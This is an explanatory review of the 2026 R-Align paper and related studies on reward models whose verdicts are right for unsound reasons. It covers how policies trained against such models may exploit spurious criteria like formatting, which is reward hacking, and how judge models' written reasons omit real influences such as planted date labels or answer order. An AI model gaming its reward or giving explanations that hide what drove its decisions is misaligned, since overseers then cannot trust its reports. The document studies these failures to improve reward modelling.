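*R-Align*, a February 2026 paper by Lai and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the AI company StepFun, starts with two generative reward models that have almost the same accuracy: Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model, and RRM-32B, a specialized reward model. They scored 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human annotators explain their preferences. Their scores were also close on RewardBench 2 (87.9% and 88.5%) and on PPE's human votes (65.2% and 65.1%).

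The researchers used each one to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO. Another model had written a reference answer to every prompt. The policy received a reward of +1 if the reward model preferred its answer to the reference, and −1 otherwise. An answer also received −1 if it was more than 60% longer than a short reference or more than 40% longer than a long one.

The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The length limit makes it unlikely that the RRM-32B policy failed simply by writing ever longer answers.

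### Right verdict, wrong reason

To explain the difference, Lai and colleagues examined the reasons the two reward models wrote for their verdicts on the benchmarks. They call a verdict *spuriously correct* if it names the right answer but the reasons given don't identify what made that answer better.

In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly and they froze in front of everyone. Answer A sympathizes and gives a short bulleted list of tips for recovering. Answer B explains that fear of public speaking involves the amygdala and recommends more practice. The reward model picks A because the list is easier to scan than B's dense paragraph. The reference judgment also picks A, but because A is kind and B is cold. This item therefore raises the reward model's accuracy even though the model's reasons are wrong. If formatting really decided the verdict, a policy trained on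 this reward model would learn to write bullet points for upset people, whether or not the advice was kind.

The *spurious correctness rate* is the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons. The *fidelity score* is the share of all items with both a correct verdict and sound reasons, so

$$\text{fidelity} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness rate}).$$

On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B had a spurious correctness rate of 40.0%, which gives a fidelity score of $74.1 \times 0.600 = 44.5$. RRM-32B had a rate of 59.0%, which gives a fidelity score of 30.6.

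| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B (%) | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| Spurious correctness, RRM-32B (%) | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |
| Fidelity, Qwen3-14B | 44.5 | 70.2 | 41.1 |
| Fidelity, RRM-32B | 30.6 | 56.0 | 24.5 |

Stronger models generally gave unsound reasons for a smaller share of their correct verdicts. On HelpSteer3, the rate was 11.7% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning and 20.5% for the chat version. The paper concludes that reasoning before the verdict helps, but for DeepSeek-V3.2 such reasoning raised the rate on all three benchmarks.

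Lai and colleagues also trained reward models from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They rewarded one version of each for every correct verdict and the other, which they call R-Align, only when the reasons also matched the reference. With verdict-only training, the 14B model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its spurious correctness rate also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. The R-Align version reached 76.3% accuracy with a spurious correctness rate of 29.2%.

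### How much the correlations show

Fidelity predicted the quality of the trained policies much better than accuracy did. On HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE, fidelity's correlations with the policies' average performance were 0.95, 0.92 and 0.96, while accuracy's were 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22.

These correlations are based on only seven policies, so the 95% intervals are wide, roughly −0.53 to 0.88 for the correlation of 0.37 and 0.68 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.95. The researchers trained four of the seven reward models themselves, including two trained specifically to give reasons that match the references.

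The low correlations for accuracy also depend heavily on the one policy that collapsed. The published scores allow a calculation for the other six:

| Correlation with policy performance, without RRM-32B | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Fidelity is still ahead on every benchmark, but six policies are too few to establish differences of this size. In one of the remaining comparisons, verdict-only training lowered the fidelity of Qwen3-14B on all three benchmarks, yet the resulting policy averaged 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 of the policy trained with the original Qwen3-14B.

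RRM-32B is also the only one of the seven reward models that isn't built on Qwen3, the policy's model family. A mismatch in lineage hurt policies in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, so it might explain part of the collapse here. The experiment can't separate its effect from that of unsound reasons.

The comparison between the two training methods is better evidence, because the paired reward models share a base model, training data and settings. Policies trained with the R-Align versions averaged 59.7 and 61.7, compared with 57.6 and 59.4 for the verdict-only versions and 53.9 for the starting policy. The gains were largest on tests of open-ended conversation, but the smaller R-Align model's policy was worse at following instructions (26.9 against 30.3). Both average gains exceed two points, which is encouraging, but the paper reports only one result per reward model, so it's hard to know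 how much the gains would change with a different seed.

### Who decides which reasons are sound

Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons agreed with them. For HelpSteer3, it merged human annotators' comments into one judgment. The other two benchmarks contain only labels, so the researchers told Gemini-3-Pro which answer was labeled better and asked it to explain why.

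The references for PPE are especially doubtful because they are one model's guesses at why a website user preferred an answer. When Gemini-3-Pro predicted these votes without seeing them, it was right only 62.7% of the time, less often than RRM-32B. Yet it found unsound reasons in just 1.6% of its own correct verdicts. The R-Align models also learned from references written by Gemini-3-Pro, so a benchmark built from the same kind of reference gives them an advantage.

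To check the automatic judge, Gemini-3-Pro, human annotators examined 53 HelpSteer3 items on which Qwen3-14B had chosen correctly, and decided whether Qwen3-14B's reasons agreed with the reference. Measured against their decisions, Gemini-3-Pro had an F1 score of 0.90. F1 combines false alarms and missed cases into one number, and 1 is perfect. If 60% of the reasons really agreed, a judge that approved everything would score only 0.75. However, the annotators did not check whether the references were right, and they tested the judge only on the dataset whose references came from people.

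There can also be more than one good reason to prefer an answer. Answer A might be both kinder and more accurate, and a reward model that mentions only its accuracy would fail if the reference mentions only its kindness. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this problem but consider it minor in practice, because strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro rarely fail the check, which suggests that good judges converge on the same reasons. This is a fair reply to the claim that the references are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that people would converge on those reasons too, because strong language models may resemble one another more than they resemble human readers.

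### Rival measures

Two groups at Alibaba have compared models' reasons with those people wrote. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to split annotators' comments on HelpSteer3 into separate points. Each model listed a fixed number of reasons, such as five, and another language model matched them to the human points. Each reason could match only one point, so a vague remark couldn't count several times. The score, *rationale consistency*, is the average share of human points that the model's reasons matched.

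In one item, a user wanted short advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The annotator made four points, including that the losing answer left out the game's name and exceeded the limit. The OpenAI models o3 and o3-mini both chose the right answer. o3 found three of the four points, while o3-mini found none and praised the winning answer for its emoji and for stating that it kept to the limit. Across the benchmark, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower.

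Even the best of the 19 models found only about 40% of the points humans made. This weakens the argument that good judges converge, although finding every point is harder than finding the decisive one. The choice of model used to match the points made little difference, since two quite different ones gave almost perfectly correlated scores.

This experiment supports *R-Align*. Training on verdicts alone again made the reasons worse, lowering consistency from 25% to 21%, while rewarding the reasons as well raised it to 37%. The researchers then trained a policy with each kind of reward model. On Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, the policy whose reward model was also trained on reasons scored 69.1, compared with 62.0 for the other. On hard prompts it scored 21.2 against 19.1, with overlapping error margins. This is the closest thing to a replication of the effect on policies, but two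 policies are too few to test the correlations.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 26% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 came with flawed critiques, compared with 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. *R-Align* reports a rate of 12% for Gemini-2.5-Pro on the same dataset. The two papers use different scoring methods, and the gap shows how much the rate depends on who supplies the reference and how strictly the critique must match it.

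In the same study, Gemini-2.5-Pro classified critiques on 49 annotated items correctly 73% of the time when it assessed them directly, without a reference, and 92% of the time when it compared their main points with a human critique. Smaller models did much worse without the human critique.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, nevertheless object to comparing reasons with a reference, because a valid reason can differ from the reference and a similar one can rest on a false claim. Their alternative, DeCert, breaks a judgment into separate claims. Language models then check whether the answers support each claim, whether the claims cover the important differences between the answers, and whether the claims together support the verdict. DeCert doesn't need references, but its results depend on the models that do the checking.

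Sun and colleagues also tested the smaller R-Align model on HelpSteer3. It chose correctly 70.4% of the time with the responses in their original order, but was right in both orders only 56.7% of the time. For untrained Qwen3-8B, the figures were 65.2% and 53.6%. So the verdicts were still sensitive to order after R-Align's training, whatever its effect on the reasons.

### Do the reasons drive the verdict?

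*R-Align* attributes the link between fidelity and a policy's quality to policies exploiting the bad criteria their reward models rely on. This explanation holds only if the reward models decide by the criteria they write down. Fidelity could predict quality even if the written reasons played no part in the verdict, for instance because more capable models both judge and explain better.

There is good evidence that judges' written reasons omit things that influence their choices. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached false labels, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, to otherwise unchanged answers. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date, and it never mentioned dates in its reasons. Claude 3 Haiku's choices on creative writing shifted by 71 points, also without any mention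 of dates. Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its reasons on factual questions, but its choices shifted by 37 points.

The judges in this experiment had to return a choice and a brief reason, apparently in that order. A reason written after the choice can't have influenced it, so the result may be less damaging for reward models that reason first. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested a stricter form of reasoning first. The judge had to record evidence from the text, then score the answers using only those notes, which it could not edit. This made both verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to false labels.

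Stronger models' written reasons look better when the right reason is known. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between an original machine learning research design and a copy in which the researchers had planted a flaw. When the more capable models chose correctly, their reasons named the flaw more than 86% of the time, according to a separate judge model. The order of the two designs still affected many verdicts, and the stated reasons would not reveal this effect.

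Training can also make a model's verdicts contradict its reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that this happened when a model was rewarded only for its reasons. A fidelity score would detect the problem because it also requires a correct verdict, but it can't detect a model that writes good reasons and reaches the correct verdict in some other way.

Sun and colleagues changed an important point in one answer from each of about 1,000 pairs, then checked whether the judge's reasons changed with it. DeCert training raised the share of updated reasons from 64.5% to 88.9% for a Llama model and from 87.2% to 93.4% for a Qwen model. Sun and colleagues concede that these results don't establish how the models decide.

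A more direct test would edit the feature that the reward model cites and check whether the verdict changes. In the example of the failed presentation, an evaluator could turn A's bullet points into ordinary sentences. If the reward model then switched to B, the formatting had determined its original verdict. If it still preferred A, it may have had the right preference but explained it badly. In that case, the fidelity score would have penalized it for an error that a policy could not exploit.
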